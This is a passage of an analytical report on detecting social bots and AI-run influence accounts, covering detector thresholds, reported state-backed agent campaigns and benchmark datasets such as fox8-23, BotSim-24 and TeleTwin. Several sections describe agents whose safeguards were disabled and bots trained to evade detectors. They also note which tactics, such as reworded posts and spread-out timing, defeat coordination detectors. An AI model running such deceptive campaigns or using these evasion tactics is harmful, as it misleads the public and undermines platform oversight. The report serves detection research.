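The choice of threshold can reverse a comparison. Yang and colleagues collected 2,000 tweets about each of two cryptocurrencies and 2,000 about Apple shares. At a threshold of 0.5, likely bots had posted a larger share of the tweets about the cryptocurrencies than of those about Apple, but at 0.7 the order reversed. Many of the cryptocurrency tweets came from accounts scoring around 0.6, while more of the accounts tweeting about Apple scored near 1. The same reversal could happen between two dates, so anyone who reports a trend at one threshold should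 check that it also appears at others.

The treatment of deleted accounts matters almost as much. Varol (2022), in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter’s bot problem?*, took archived tweets and scored the accounts with BotometerLite, which needs only profile data. Of these accounts, 11.3% had been deleted within the past year. Varol got three estimates:

- 8.6% of the surviving accounts were probably bots, based on their current profiles.
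- 16.5% of all the accounts were probably bots, based on their profiles when they tweeted.
- About 20% were bots if every deleted account counted as one.

Scoring accounts late nearly halved the estimate, partly because Twitter had removed some bots in the meantime. A tracker that collects posts first and fetches the profiles months later would therefore report fewer bots than one that scores accounts immediately.

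Earlier studies didn't produce a firm figure either. Varol and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 9% to 15% of accounts were bots, but they looked only at active accounts that tweeted in English. They set the threshold for classifying an account as a bot where it gave the best accuracy on labelled accounts, and their estimate varied with the mix of simple and sophisticated bots in the training data. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (2022), a survey of such studies, gives a range of about 9% to 21% and an average of 12.5%, with a margin of two points. That margin is too narrow, because the studies measured different populations and averaging their results doesn't remove errors they share, such as those from using the same detector.

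Musk completed the purchase in October 2022 without any agreement on how many accounts were bots. In March 2026 a US jury found that he had misled Twitter's shareholders, after a trial that focused largely on his claims about bots, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Musk testified that Twitter's 5% figure seemed to rest on little data and a flawed method, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Jury to Decide if Twitter Deal ‘On Hold’ Post Was Fraud* reports. The case was about what he had told investors, so the verdict did not establish what share of accounts were bots.

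### What a check by hand can catch

Botometer's makers and its critics agree that researchers should check a sample of its results by hand. Gallwitz and Kreil describe two studies that did this. In one, on tweets about wearing masks during the pandemic, the researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen accounts and found no bots, though Botometer had flagged 29 of the accounts. The flagged share and the false positive rate were therefore both 5.8%, and the correction formula gives a prevalence of zero. In the other, Poddar and colleagues checked the 68 of 675 accounts that Botometer had scored at 0.5 or higher and found that only one was automated.

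Checking only the flagged accounts, as Poddar and colleagues did, exposes false positives but can't reveal a fall in recall. In the worked example, when recall halves from 0.90, the detector flags 7,000 accounts with a precision of 32%. If recall had stayed at 0.90 and the number of AI-run accounts had halved instead, it would have flagged 7,125, also with a precision of 32%. Someone who checked only the flagged accounts could hardly tell the two situations apart.

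After the fall in recall, 3% of the accounts that the detector did not flag are AI-run, compared with 0.3% after a real decline. A tracker can find this out only by labelling a random sample of unflagged accounts, which has to be large because nearly all of them are human. The labellers must also be able to recognise the AI-run accounts that the detector missed. People missed most of the social spambots in the 2017 experiment, so labellers could miss many of the same accounts as the detector and wrongly conclude that the decline was real.

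## How do AI-run influence accounts differ from the bots in the old datasets, and do older detectors catch them?

The halved recall in those worked examples was hypothetical. To measure the real loss, researchers need reliably identified AI-run accounts, and few are public. Most of the evidence comes from governments, journalists, platforms and AI companies, who describe the accounts but seldom release enough data to test a detector.

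### What investigators have documented

In July 2024 the US Justice Department (2024) announced a search of 968 X accounts that belonged to a Russian bot farm. The state broadcaster RT had developed the farm's software, and the FSB, Russia's security service, operated it. The software used AI to create profiles of invented people, many of them supposedly American, and the operators used these to promote messages that suited the Russian government. X suspended the remaining accounts. Because the operators did the promoting, the accounts may not have been AI-run in the strict sense, where a model chooses the posts and actions.

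By 2026, software seemed to be doing more of the work of running influence accounts. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that groups in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on Chinese open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of these agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that normally stop a model from doing this. The investigation's sources, security researchers and anonymous US officials, described the campaigns as crude.

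The Iranian campaign worried them most. Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and had nearly 80,000 followers, according to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a longer repost of the investigation. This is probably the Iranian network in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which came out three weeks before the investigation. The Combat Antisemitism Movement, an advocacy group, says the network in Meta's report had about 79,400 followers. Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

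If the two networks are the same, the most worrying campaign had only 35 accounts on Meta's platforms. It is also unclear how much of it AI ran. The Times's sources said agents had generated the accounts, while Axios describes operators who shared memes. Meta's report describes, more generally, AI "embedded within automated systems" that produce and distribute content with little human help. Outsiders can't tell from these reports which posts a model chose.

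A US security official and the company accused of running one of the Israeli campaigns also describe it differently. The official told the Times that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, had used agents to create thousands of accounts. These accounts commented on the coming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. IntelEye denies that it runs influence campaigns. Its co-founder Maor Sellek called the work defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts and given them to agents, that only about 1,000 worked, and that their attempts to boost engagement were not very successful.

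People did much more of the work in the two operations described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026). The Russian operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operation used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports, and posted comments in bulk.

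### Which of the old signals change

None of these reports gives the figures a detector would use. The best-measured case is still fox8, a botnet of 1,140 Twitter accounts that Yang and Menczer found in 2023 after some of the accounts accidentally posted ChatGPT's refusal messages. It promoted cryptocurrency websites, not a political cause, and was only partly AI-run. ChatGPT apparently wrote posts and replies, but Yang and Menczer think fixed rules set how often each account posted, replied or retweeted. An AI agent could control how often an account does these things as well as write the text.

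Repeated text is the signal that AI changes most. Traditional spambots posted the same links and advertisements repeatedly, but a language model can word the same message differently each time. The accounts still share a subject. The most common hashtags in fox8 were about cryptocurrency, and about 3% of an average account's tweets linked to one of three websites with the same IP address. The refusal messages were also repetitive. Yang and Menczer counted 1,205 tweets that revealed the use of ChatGPT, and 81% of them were responses to requests for harmful content. This clue will probably become rarer, since a model without safeguards refuses fewer requests.

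Using AI changes an account's posting rhythm only if the AI controls the timing. A program that posts every hour is just as regular when a language model writes the posts. An agent that decides when to post could be less regular, but nobody has published posting times for the campaigns in the Times investigation.

A detector that looks at accounts one at a time can miss how similarly the fox8 bots behaved. On average, 26% of a bot's tweets were original posts, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes, which is unremarkable for a single account. But the bots clustered around similar mixes, while the human accounts that Yang and Menczer used for comparison varied much more.

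An account's age depends on how the operator got it, not on whether AI runs it. An account that an agent opens has a recent creation date. A bought account can be any age because it keeps its original creation date, and it often comes with the previous owner's followers and old posts. The two versions of the IntelEye story, in which the accounts were either created by agents or bought, would therefore give a detector different data.

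Most of the fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, but the three websites they promoted were registered only in February 2023. Yang and Menczer do not establish where the accounts came from. The accounts had about 150 tweets each, or one every 17 days for a seven-year-old account. A detector that divides an account's tweets by its age would get that low rate even if the account had posted constantly for the past month, because it would mostly be averaging over the years before the botnet became active.

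Bought followers follow many accounts but have few followers themselves, so follower ratios were a good way to detect them. The fox8 accounts had a much less lopsided ratio, with an average of 74 followers and 140 accounts followed. Accounts in the Iranian network on Instagram averaged at least 2,500 followers. If those followers were real people, their number is better evidence of the posts' appeal than of who or what wrote them. If the operators had bought them, the signs of automation would be in the followers' accounts.

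A single AI-run account can occupy a different network position from an older bot, because it can hold conversations with strangers and so have links to real people as well as to other bots. The group's position changes much less. The average fox8 account followed 13 others in the botnet and was followed by 14, and these numbers varied little between accounts, unlike follower counts in ordinary networks. Any two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two accounts in a comparison group of people interested in AI. Meta disclosed another Iranian network, on Instagram, in March 2026, about five months before the one described above. Its accounts also supported one another, with a second layer amplifying the invented personas, according to The Record.

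Yang and Menczer conclude that the fox8 accounts can be identified by their coordination. But they did not run a coordination detector, so it is unknown how many of the accounts one would have found, or how many real cryptocurrency fans it would have wrongly flagged.

### Older detectors on the fox8 botnet

Yang and Menczer ran Botometer on the botnet, and it found almost none of the accounts. Botometer scored accounts from 0 to 5 at the time, and with a threshold of 2.5 its recall was close to zero for the overall score and for each of the separate scores for different classes of bot. They attribute this to Botometer's training data, which predated ChatGPT, and to the accounts' human-like behaviour.

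Botometer had not been trained on the Fox8 botnet, and that alone could account for much of its failure, rather than the bots' use of a language model. Echeverría and colleagues' detector did just as badly on some unfamiliar bots that had no language model. Qiao and colleagues' detector recognised most of the Fox8 bots after training only on older datasets, though the much older human accounts in that test may have made the task easier.

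Yang and Menczer also tried two tools that look for machine-written text. GPTZero gave everything a score near zero, even tweets in which the account called itself an AI language model. OpenAI's classifier, released in January 2023, also failed when they joined all of an account's tweets into one document. It did better on single tweets. Those with refusal messages usually scored very high, while scores for the rest were spread over the whole range from 0 to 100.

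Yang and Menczer scored each tweet separately and averaged the results for each account. The bots averaged 57.7 and the humans 48.6. With a threshold of 52.7, the method had an F1 of 0.84 on a set with equal numbers of bots and humans. They chose the threshold to maximise F1 on those same accounts, so this figure somewhat overstates how well the method would work on others.

The classifier performed much worse on ordinary accounts. Yang and Menczer drew a random sample of accounts that had tweeted in one week of May 2023, and 1,986 had at least one English tweet of their own that the classifier could score. It flagged 815 of them, or 41%. Yang and Menczer then examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand. Only a few looked suspicious, and even those could not be definitely attributed to a language model. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier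 had scored "thank you" and "amen" above 60. If AI-written accounts were as rare at the time as Yang and Menczer believed, the false positive rate was around 40%.

### An experiment with bots that adapt

Fox8's operator was careless, and nothing suggests that the accounts changed their behaviour in response to a detector. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) studied bots that did. Its data came from an earlier experiment on DartPost, a research platform built to resemble real social networks, with 225 recruited participants and 80 bots. The bots were divided into four campaigns that each promoted one opinion, such as support for a 2% wealth tax. Participants were asked to spend at least half an hour a day on the platform for five days, but only 86 were active, 32 of them daily. Each day they could report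 accounts they suspected were bots, and they earned a bonus for accurate reports.

One program controlled the 20 bots in each campaign. Before the experiment, it had learned by trial and error in a simulated network, a method called reinforcement learning. It gained points when bots won human followers or shifted opinions, and lost points when a detector suspended a bot. At each step it could make a bot post with a chosen sentiment, follow an account, like a post or do nothing, or it could activate a reserve account. The experiment tests what happens when software chooses an account's actions partly to avoid detection. The program was not a language model, so these were not strictly AI-run accounts.

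La Gatta and colleagues trained two detectors on older datasets and applied them to DartPost without changes. RFS is a random forest that uses profile and behaviour data, such as follower counts and posting frequency. BotBuster combines separate models for an account's posts, profile and posting patterns. The researchers also gave general-purpose language models a few labelled examples and asked them to classify the accounts. The table includes Mistral 24B, the most accurate of these language models on TwiBot-20. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

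| Detector | Trained on | Accuracy on that dataset | Accuracy on DartPost | Recall on DartPost | False positive rate on DartPost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster | TwiBot-20 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| BotBuster | cresci-2017 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| BotBuster | caverlee-2011 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| RFS | TwiBot-20 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| RFS | cresci-2017 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
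| RFS | caverlee-2011 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 24B | A few examples in the prompt | 0.67 (TwiBot-20) | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Participants, any report counts | – | – | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Participants, weighted by skill | – | – | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The paper reports a total of 305 accounts, but its figures fit a smaller test, with 80 bots and 76 humans for the detectors and 80 bots and 86 humans for the participants. With so few accounts, any accuracy between about 0.42 and 0.58 is compatible with guessing. Six of the seven detectors in the table are in that range, and the seventh, RFS trained on cresci-2017, is below it. RFS trained on caverlee-2011 has perfect recall only because it flagged every account as a bot.

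The participants look better than the detectors, but their best result depends on information the detectors didn't have. La Gatta and colleagues weighted each person's reports by that person's F1, which they could calculate only because they knew which accounts were bots. When they counted any single report as a flag, accuracy was 0.58, barely above BotBuster's 0.56. Nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots, and participants did not measurably improve over the five days. Several reports were better evidence than one, since 47% of accounts with one report were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and six of the seven with four. Native English speakers had a much higher F1 than other participants (0.52 against 0.15), which matters when hiring annotators.

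The experiment doesn't show that adaptation caused the whole fall in accuracy. DartPost was a small, short-lived network where accounts began with three to six connections on average, so a follower count that would be suspicious on Twitter could be normal there. The detectors might have failed on simple bots too, but the experiment included none for comparison. The bots had also trained against RFS. They had not trained against BotBuster, but it did only slightly better.

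When La Gatta and colleagues retrained both detectors on labelled accounts from the experiment, accuracy rose to 0.72 for RFS and about 0.6 for BotBuster. So the simple features that RFS uses were still informative, even about bots that had learned to avoid it, and much of its earlier error came from the patterns it had learned from Twitter. However, these tests used five-fold cross-validation, so the training data included bots from the same four campaigns, and bots from a new campaign could be harder to detect.

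Adding human reports helped a little. The best combination of detectors and participants had an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the best combination of detectors alone. On a test this small, the difference is about three accounts.

### Operations that still rely on people or simple bots

Old detectors would keep more of their value if AI-run accounts were still rare, and there is good evidence that many influence operations use AI for purposes other than running accounts. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), found that operators typically combine AI with traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that in one Russian operation, much of what the Social Research Center published was original research by employees who apparently did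 not know they were working for Russians. Yet OpenAI put this operation in Category 5 of its impact scale, the first it had disrupted at that level. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of Russia's Sputnik Moldova who used it to write articles.

Some operators use AI for both writing and automation. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a campaign whose operators had ChatGPT write social media content and also asked it for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. The resulting accounts could behave as mechanically as older bots while posting better-written text.

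OpenAI's reports probably understate how common AI-run accounts are, because the company mainly sees how people use its own models. The campaigns in the Times investigation used open models. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, points out in *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* that operators can run these models on private hardware, where no company can shut them down. OpenAI is therefore least likely to see the most autonomous operations.

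Bot detectors don't help find influence operations run by people, because a detector that classifies a paid propagandist's account as human is correct. The Iranian group's fake journalists are even harder to detect when they publish through news outlets, since there may be no social media account to score.

A better reason to keep the old detectors is that they may still catch simple bots. Echeverría and colleagues' detector averaged 92% recall once it had enough examples of each kind of bot. Suppose an old detector catches 92% of today's simple bots but no AI-run accounts (Botometer caught almost none in fox8). It would catch 83% of all bots if a tenth were AI-run, and 46% if half were. The 92% figure is from 2018, though, and simple bots may have changed since then.

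Even this remaining value is mostly limited to X. The agents in the Times investigation also opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and TikTok, which have different profile fields and different ways of following and sharing. A detector trained on retweets and Twitter's user-made lists would lack many of its inputs there, even for simple bots.

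## Do the new datasets of AI-run accounts repeat the old faults?

Researchers can get labelled AI-run accounts by finding real ones, few of which are public, or by creating them. To judge whether the resulting dataset has the faults of the old Twitter benchmarks, it helps to know where the AI-run and human accounts each came from, whether both date from the same period, and how soon a newer model replaced the one behind the bots.

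Fox8-23, which Yang and Menczer built around the fox8 botnet, contains real bots, but other teams made their own. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) simulates bots on Reddit. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the GraphMind dataset, made by training language models to build a follower network that resembles a human one. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) plants invented campaigns among real Telegram channels and in a simulation of those channels.

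| Dataset | AI-run accounts | Comparison accounts | Same period? | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox8-23 | 1,140 Twitter bots from one botnet | 1,140 humans from four older Twitter datasets | No | ChatGPT |
| BotSim-24 | 1,000 simulated bots | 1,907 Reddit users | Yes | GPT-4o mini |
| GraphMind | 1,000 simulated bots | 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20 | No | Qwen3 |
| TeleTwin, real background | 5 to 20 invented channels per campaign | Up to 195 real Telegram channels | Yes | Qwen2.5 |
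| TeleTwin, simulated background | Invented channels | 100 simulated channels and 20 replayed real ones | Yes | Qwen2.5 |

The models soon went out of date. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before Yang and Menczer had finished collecting the fox8 accounts. It released a successor to GPT-4o mini in April 2025, the month the conference version of *BotSim* appeared. TeleTwin came out in October 2026 with Qwen2.5, five months after GraphMind had used the newer Qwen3. This is less of a problem for simulations, because their makers can rerun them with a new model. Simulating three months of Telegram took about 29 hours on one graphics processor. None of these teams compared older and newer generations of model, so it is unclear how much a superseded model matters for detection.

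### Fox8-23: bots from 2023, humans from years earlier

Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. They checked 100 of these by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output, so the phrase alone was a poor label. But some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites, so the team collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of them.

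The labels are credible, but all the bots seem to belong to one botnet, and Yang and Menczer warn that the operators of other botnets may be more careful.

This way of finding the bots also left two giveaways. Every bot had linked to one of three websites that did not exist before February 2023. Every bot also seems to have tweeted the search phrase, since 7,972 of the 9,112 accounts found by the search were outside the botnet, which leaves 1,140, the size of the whole botnet. The humans are very unlikely to have done either, because their tweets date from years before ChatGPT. A detector that only checks for links to the three websites should therefore separate the bots from the humans almost perfectly, much as checking for the word "earthquake" did in cresci-2017.

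Deleting the links and the phrase would be easy, but the human and bot tweets would still come from different years, and that difference may already have helped the MGDIL detector. The human accounts come from varol-2017, gilani-2017, midterm-2018 and feedback-2019. Tweets from 2016 were limited to 140 characters, half the limit for ordinary accounts in 2023, and they mention the people and events of their time. A detector that had only learned to tell 2016 tweets from 2023 tweets might label nearly every current account a bot.

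There is some evidence that the older human accounts are still a fair comparison in some respects. Average scores on OpenAI's text classifier did not differ significantly between these accounts and random accounts from May 2023 with at least four usable tweets. But this is only one measure, and a detector that uses whole tweets and profiles could identify the year from many other features.

GraphMind has the same problem, because its bots date from 2026 and its humans come from TwiBot-20. Bu and colleagues also generated follower links only among the bots, so a detector could learn to tell the simulated network from the real one.

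### BotSim-24: nobody replies to the bots

Qiao, Li and colleagues avoided the difference in dates. They collected posts and comments from six Reddit news forums, from June 2023 to June 2024, and kept 1,907 accounts that they had labelled human. They then had 1,000 AI agents take part in the same year of discussion. Each agent had an invented profile, access to news articles from those months, and a memory of what it had written. The agents were to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and US politics, and hide this by also discussing other news. To make the agents look ordinary, the team modelled their posting statistics on those of the real users and had them imitate the sentence patterns of sample comments.

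The bot labels are certain because the team created the bots. The human labels still depend on annotation, and some Reddit users may already have been using language models in 2023.

A detector that used only the posts classified 50.8% of accounts correctly, which is worse than labelling every account human (about 66%). A random forest using profile and activity figures reached 75.7%. BotRGCN, a graph network that also uses data on who replied to whom, did best, at 89.9%.

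The team then found that BotRGCN had probably benefited from a flaw in the simulation. The real users had written all their comments before the simulation began, so none had replied to a bot. A reply from a human therefore showed that the account receiving it was human too. To test this explanation, the team reversed the direction of some links, which created artificial replies from humans to bots. The accuracy of the graph networks fell at first, then rose again once so many links had been reversed that the artificial replies became a clue themselves.

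In samples from three older Twitter datasets, links from humans to bots made up 0%, 2.4% and 14.7% of all links, so people rarely interacted with the bots there either. This similarity is only partly reassuring, because influence accounts are meant to get a response from real people, and a benchmark in which nobody responds leaves out the most successful accounts.

Simulated bots may differ from real ones in other ways too. *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?* (Ng and Carley, 2025) compared simulated networks of language-model bots with real bots and humans, and found differences in both the networks and the language. *BotVerse* (2026) describes a simulator that uses real data from Bluesky. Fresh data can keep the topics current, but a closed simulation cannot show how real people would respond to the bots.

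### TRACE-Bot: high scores on both datasets, but no test across them

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 98.46% on fox8-23 and 97.50% on BotSim-24. Its detector uses the language model GPT-2 to process the text in an account's profile. A second network processes numerical profile data, the sequence of the account's actions, and the scores that two AI-text detectors gave its posts. The team trained and tested the detector on each dataset separately and did not test whether training on one worked for the other, so these accuracies don't show that it can recognise AI-run accounts in general.

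TRACE-Bot's lead over other detectors is also tiny. On fox8-23, the next best detector reached 98.03% on a test set of 456 accounts, so the difference is two accounts.

The paper's experiments suggest that profiles were the main clue. The table shows what happened when Wang and colleagues removed some of the data.

| Data the detector could use | Accuracy on fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
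| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Posts and actions, no profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| Posts only | 82.2% | 79.5% |

The detector did as well with profiles alone as with all the data on fox8-23, and slightly better on BotSim-24. It therefore did not need the AI-text scores, which the paper presents as an important innovation, to do well on either dataset.

The profiles in fox8-23 could easily reveal which half an account came from. TRACE-Bot's inputs include the account's time zone and interface language, which Twitter had stopped supplying before 2023. If some of the older human records still contain these fields, a filled-in time zone shows that the account belongs to the human half. In BotSim-24, the bots' profiles came from the simulator and the humans' from Reddit. Wang and colleagues did not check whether TRACE-Bot relied on such differences. Very small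 decision trees, like those Hays and colleagues used on the older benchmarks, would be a quick way to find out.

The paper also lists BotSim-24 as having 1,000 humans and 1,906 bots, roughly the reverse of the original counts. If the team swapped the labels as well, the recall it reports for bots on that dataset is the recall for humans.

### TeleTwin: a simulated Telegram

Telegram channels broadcast messages to subscribers and often forward messages from other channels. Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, many of them about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran. They used the messages from March to May to set up a simulation of 100 of these channels, and held back the messages from June to August to check it. The later period included the Iran–Israel war in June.

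The simulation advances one hour at a time:

1. It replays the real messages from 20 official and state-media channels, which bring in the news.
2. It calculates how many messages each of the 100 simulated channels would normally post in that hour.
3. It shows the language model up to 12 recent messages, along with the channel's description and eight of its real posts, and asks it to write or forward messages as that channel.
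4. It publishes the results, which other channels can see from the next hour.

The expected number of messages in step 2 is

messages per active day × share of days active × share of messages posted at that hour.

A channel that posts 40 messages on an active day, is active on 90% of days, and posts 5% of its messages between nine and ten in the morning would be expected to post 1.8 messages in that hour (40 × 0.9 × 0.05). The actual number varies at random, and the model may post more or less. The team also had to set the forwarding rate from real data, because small changes to the instructions had moved it between 2% and 24% of messages.

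The simulated channels were not told that a war had begun. The table compares their behaviour over the three months with that of the real channels and a simple statistical model. The model reuses old posts and becomes more active when official channels post more.

| Measure | Real channels | TeleTwin | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real daily number of messages about the conflict | – | 0.86 | 0.64 |
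| Messages about the conflict on the first day of the war, compared with the week before | 10.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Share of messages about the conflict | 27% | 52% | 22% |
| Share of forwarded messages that at least four channels forwarded | 1.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

TeleTwin followed the rise and fall of attention better than the statistical model, but its reaction to the outbreak of war was far too small. Its channels also talked about the conflict too much and forwarded the same messages too often. A simple classifier easily told the simulated posts from real ones, with an AUC of 0.96. The same kind of classifier had an AUC of about 0.65 for the statistical model's posts, which were real posts from earlier months.

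Antonakaki and Ioannidis added campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 invented channels to data from real channels. Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus one or four that promoted a fictional story. The team varied the campaigns' wording, timing, links and size, and ran several detectors that look for similar behaviour and need no training.

| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
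|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Copied posts | 1.00 | Reworded posts | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posting at the same time | Posts within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One a day, with a vaguer story | 0.87–0.94 |

Known ground truth is most useful for finding out why a detector fails. The team knows which channels belong to a campaign and can change one thing at a time, such as wording or timing, so it can tell which change caused the failure. Comparisons between the old Twitter datasets could not isolate the cause because the bots, the humans and the labelling all changed together.

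Despite an AUC of 0.87 to 0.94, the ten most suspicious channels in the quiet campaigns included at most one campaign channel on average, because real channels outnumbered the invented ones. Catching 80% of the channels in the harder of the two quiet campaigns meant also flagging 16.6% of the real channels. These false alarms affected about 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels.

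Those figures are accurate only if none of the real channels were secretly coordinating. Telegram publishes no data on removed accounts, so only the labels on the planted channels are certain. If the detector found a campaign among the real channels, the benchmark would count it as a false alarm.

The planted channels were also unrealistic in some ways. They had only two weeks of history, whereas real operators often use old accounts. Real channels could not react to the planted ones, most of which posted about 14 times a day, with ten ordinary posts and four for the campaign. The detectors in this study did not learn from the labels, so they could not exploit that regularity, but a detector trained on the dataset could. It could also learn to recognise Qwen2.5's writing style.

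Antonakaki and Ioannidis could measure a campaign's influence because simulated channels can respond to it. When some channels followed the campaign's accounts, 15 simulated channels repeated its story in their own words, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in another. No channel repeated the story when none followed those accounts.

But the detectors stopped working in the simulation. The detector that compares meanings had identified the same kind of campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC here was only about 0.6. The simulated campaign channels published about 45 ordinary posts a day instead of ten, which made the campaign harder to detect. The larger problem was that the other simulated channels were too similar to one another. They reacted to the same news and used the same model, so their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the real channels.

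A simulation can therefore make bots too easy to find, as the missing replies did in BotSim-24, or too hard to find, as the uniform background did in TeleTwin. Antonakaki and Ioannidis recommend measuring how similar a simulation's accounts are to each other and comparing the result with real data.

### Planting messages in real streams

In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) used a GPT model to write messages and embedded them in real social media streams, so the labels apply to messages instead of accounts. The best of the detectors Grimme compared was based on RoBERTa, a language model often used to classify text. The method first estimates whether each message is AI-written, then combines the results by user, period and topic to look for small campaigns. It recovered clear patterns in the synthetic campaigns.

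Combining results from many messages by the same account can make a mediocre detector much more useful. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written messages and 5% of human ones. It would flag about 16 of 20 messages from an AI-run account and about one of 20 from a human, so the two would be easy to tell apart. This works only if the errors are mostly independent. OpenAI's classifier gave high scores to short tweets such as "thank you", and a detector with that weakness would repeatedly flag a person who writes short tweets.

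Researchers know which messages were planted and which campaign each belongs to, so they can test both steps without annotators. They can count how many planted messages the detector found, then check whether the suspicious clusters match the planted campaigns. The background messages are real, so the detector has to find the planted ones among the slang, repetition and sudden changes of subject that simulations tend to lack.

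The drawback is that a planted message has no real history. Nobody in the stream replied to it, and no operator chose its audience or changed tactics after a failure. The planted messages also came from a GPT model, whereas the operators in the Times investigation used Chinese open models. As in TeleTwin, the real messages are only presumed to be human. In recent data some of them are probably AI-written, so a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as producing false positives.

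Grimme then applied the method to data from the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. Nobody knew which of these messages a model had written, so there was no ground truth to check the results against. The increase may well be real, but a rising false positive rate, or more people polishing their posts with chatbots, could produce the same result, and the method's success on planted messages doesn't rule out either explanation.

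### What can old accounts show about new bots?

If language models make bots' posts look human, detectors might rely on the history of the account instead. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, by the independent researcher Gaurang Katyal, tests this idea on 1,387 human and 1,045 bot accounts from Twitter, collected in 2017 and 2018. A random forest that used account age, follower counts, profile settings and similar data had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one that used only the profile description and a sample post. Adding the text to the account data raised the AUC only slightly, to 0.981.

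In this dataset, 46% of the humans were verified, compared with 1% of the bots. Labelling verified accounts human and all others bots would be right for about 69% of accounts, so the badge is a strong clue, but it can't by itself explain an AUC of 0.977. When Katyal removed the badge and the other features in its group, which record whether the profile has a description or a custom picture, the AUC fell by only about 0.001.

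The badge is also a sign that many of the humans were prominent. The humans had gained an average of 741 followers a day, and the bots about nine. Even on a logarithmic average, which limits the effect of a few celebrities, the humans had about 9,800 followers and the bots about 175. Removing the badge leaves this difference in follower counts. A detector trained on these accounts may partly be separating famous people from everyone else, and it could mistake an ordinary person with 100 followers for a bot.

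Katyal also tested what would happen if operators rewrote their posts to look more human. Katyal simulated this without a language model, using a program that removed some links, hashtags and mentions from the bots' tweets and reduced capital letters and repeated punctuation. The text detector's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The account-history detector's AUC necessarily stayed at 0.981, because none of its features depend on the text. In a harsher test, Katyal replaced the bots' text measurements with values drawn from human accounts, and the text detector's AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing.

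In this dataset, account history was far more informative than a description and a single post, and rewriting a post doesn't change when an account was created. But the results don't show that bots run by language models have account histories like those of bots from 2017. An agent that talks to people may gain real followers, and Katyal acknowledges that operators can buy old accounts and that the verified badge now means less.

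Katyal also tested the detector on a public sample of 100 unlabelled accounts from TwiBot-20, and it scored 16 of them above 0.5. Some of the 16 looked like obvious bots, with names ending in long strings of digits, and Katyal takes this as a sign that the detector works on other data. But about 56% of the labelled accounts in TwiBot-20 are bots. If the sample has a similar mix, the detector found fewer than a third of its bots.

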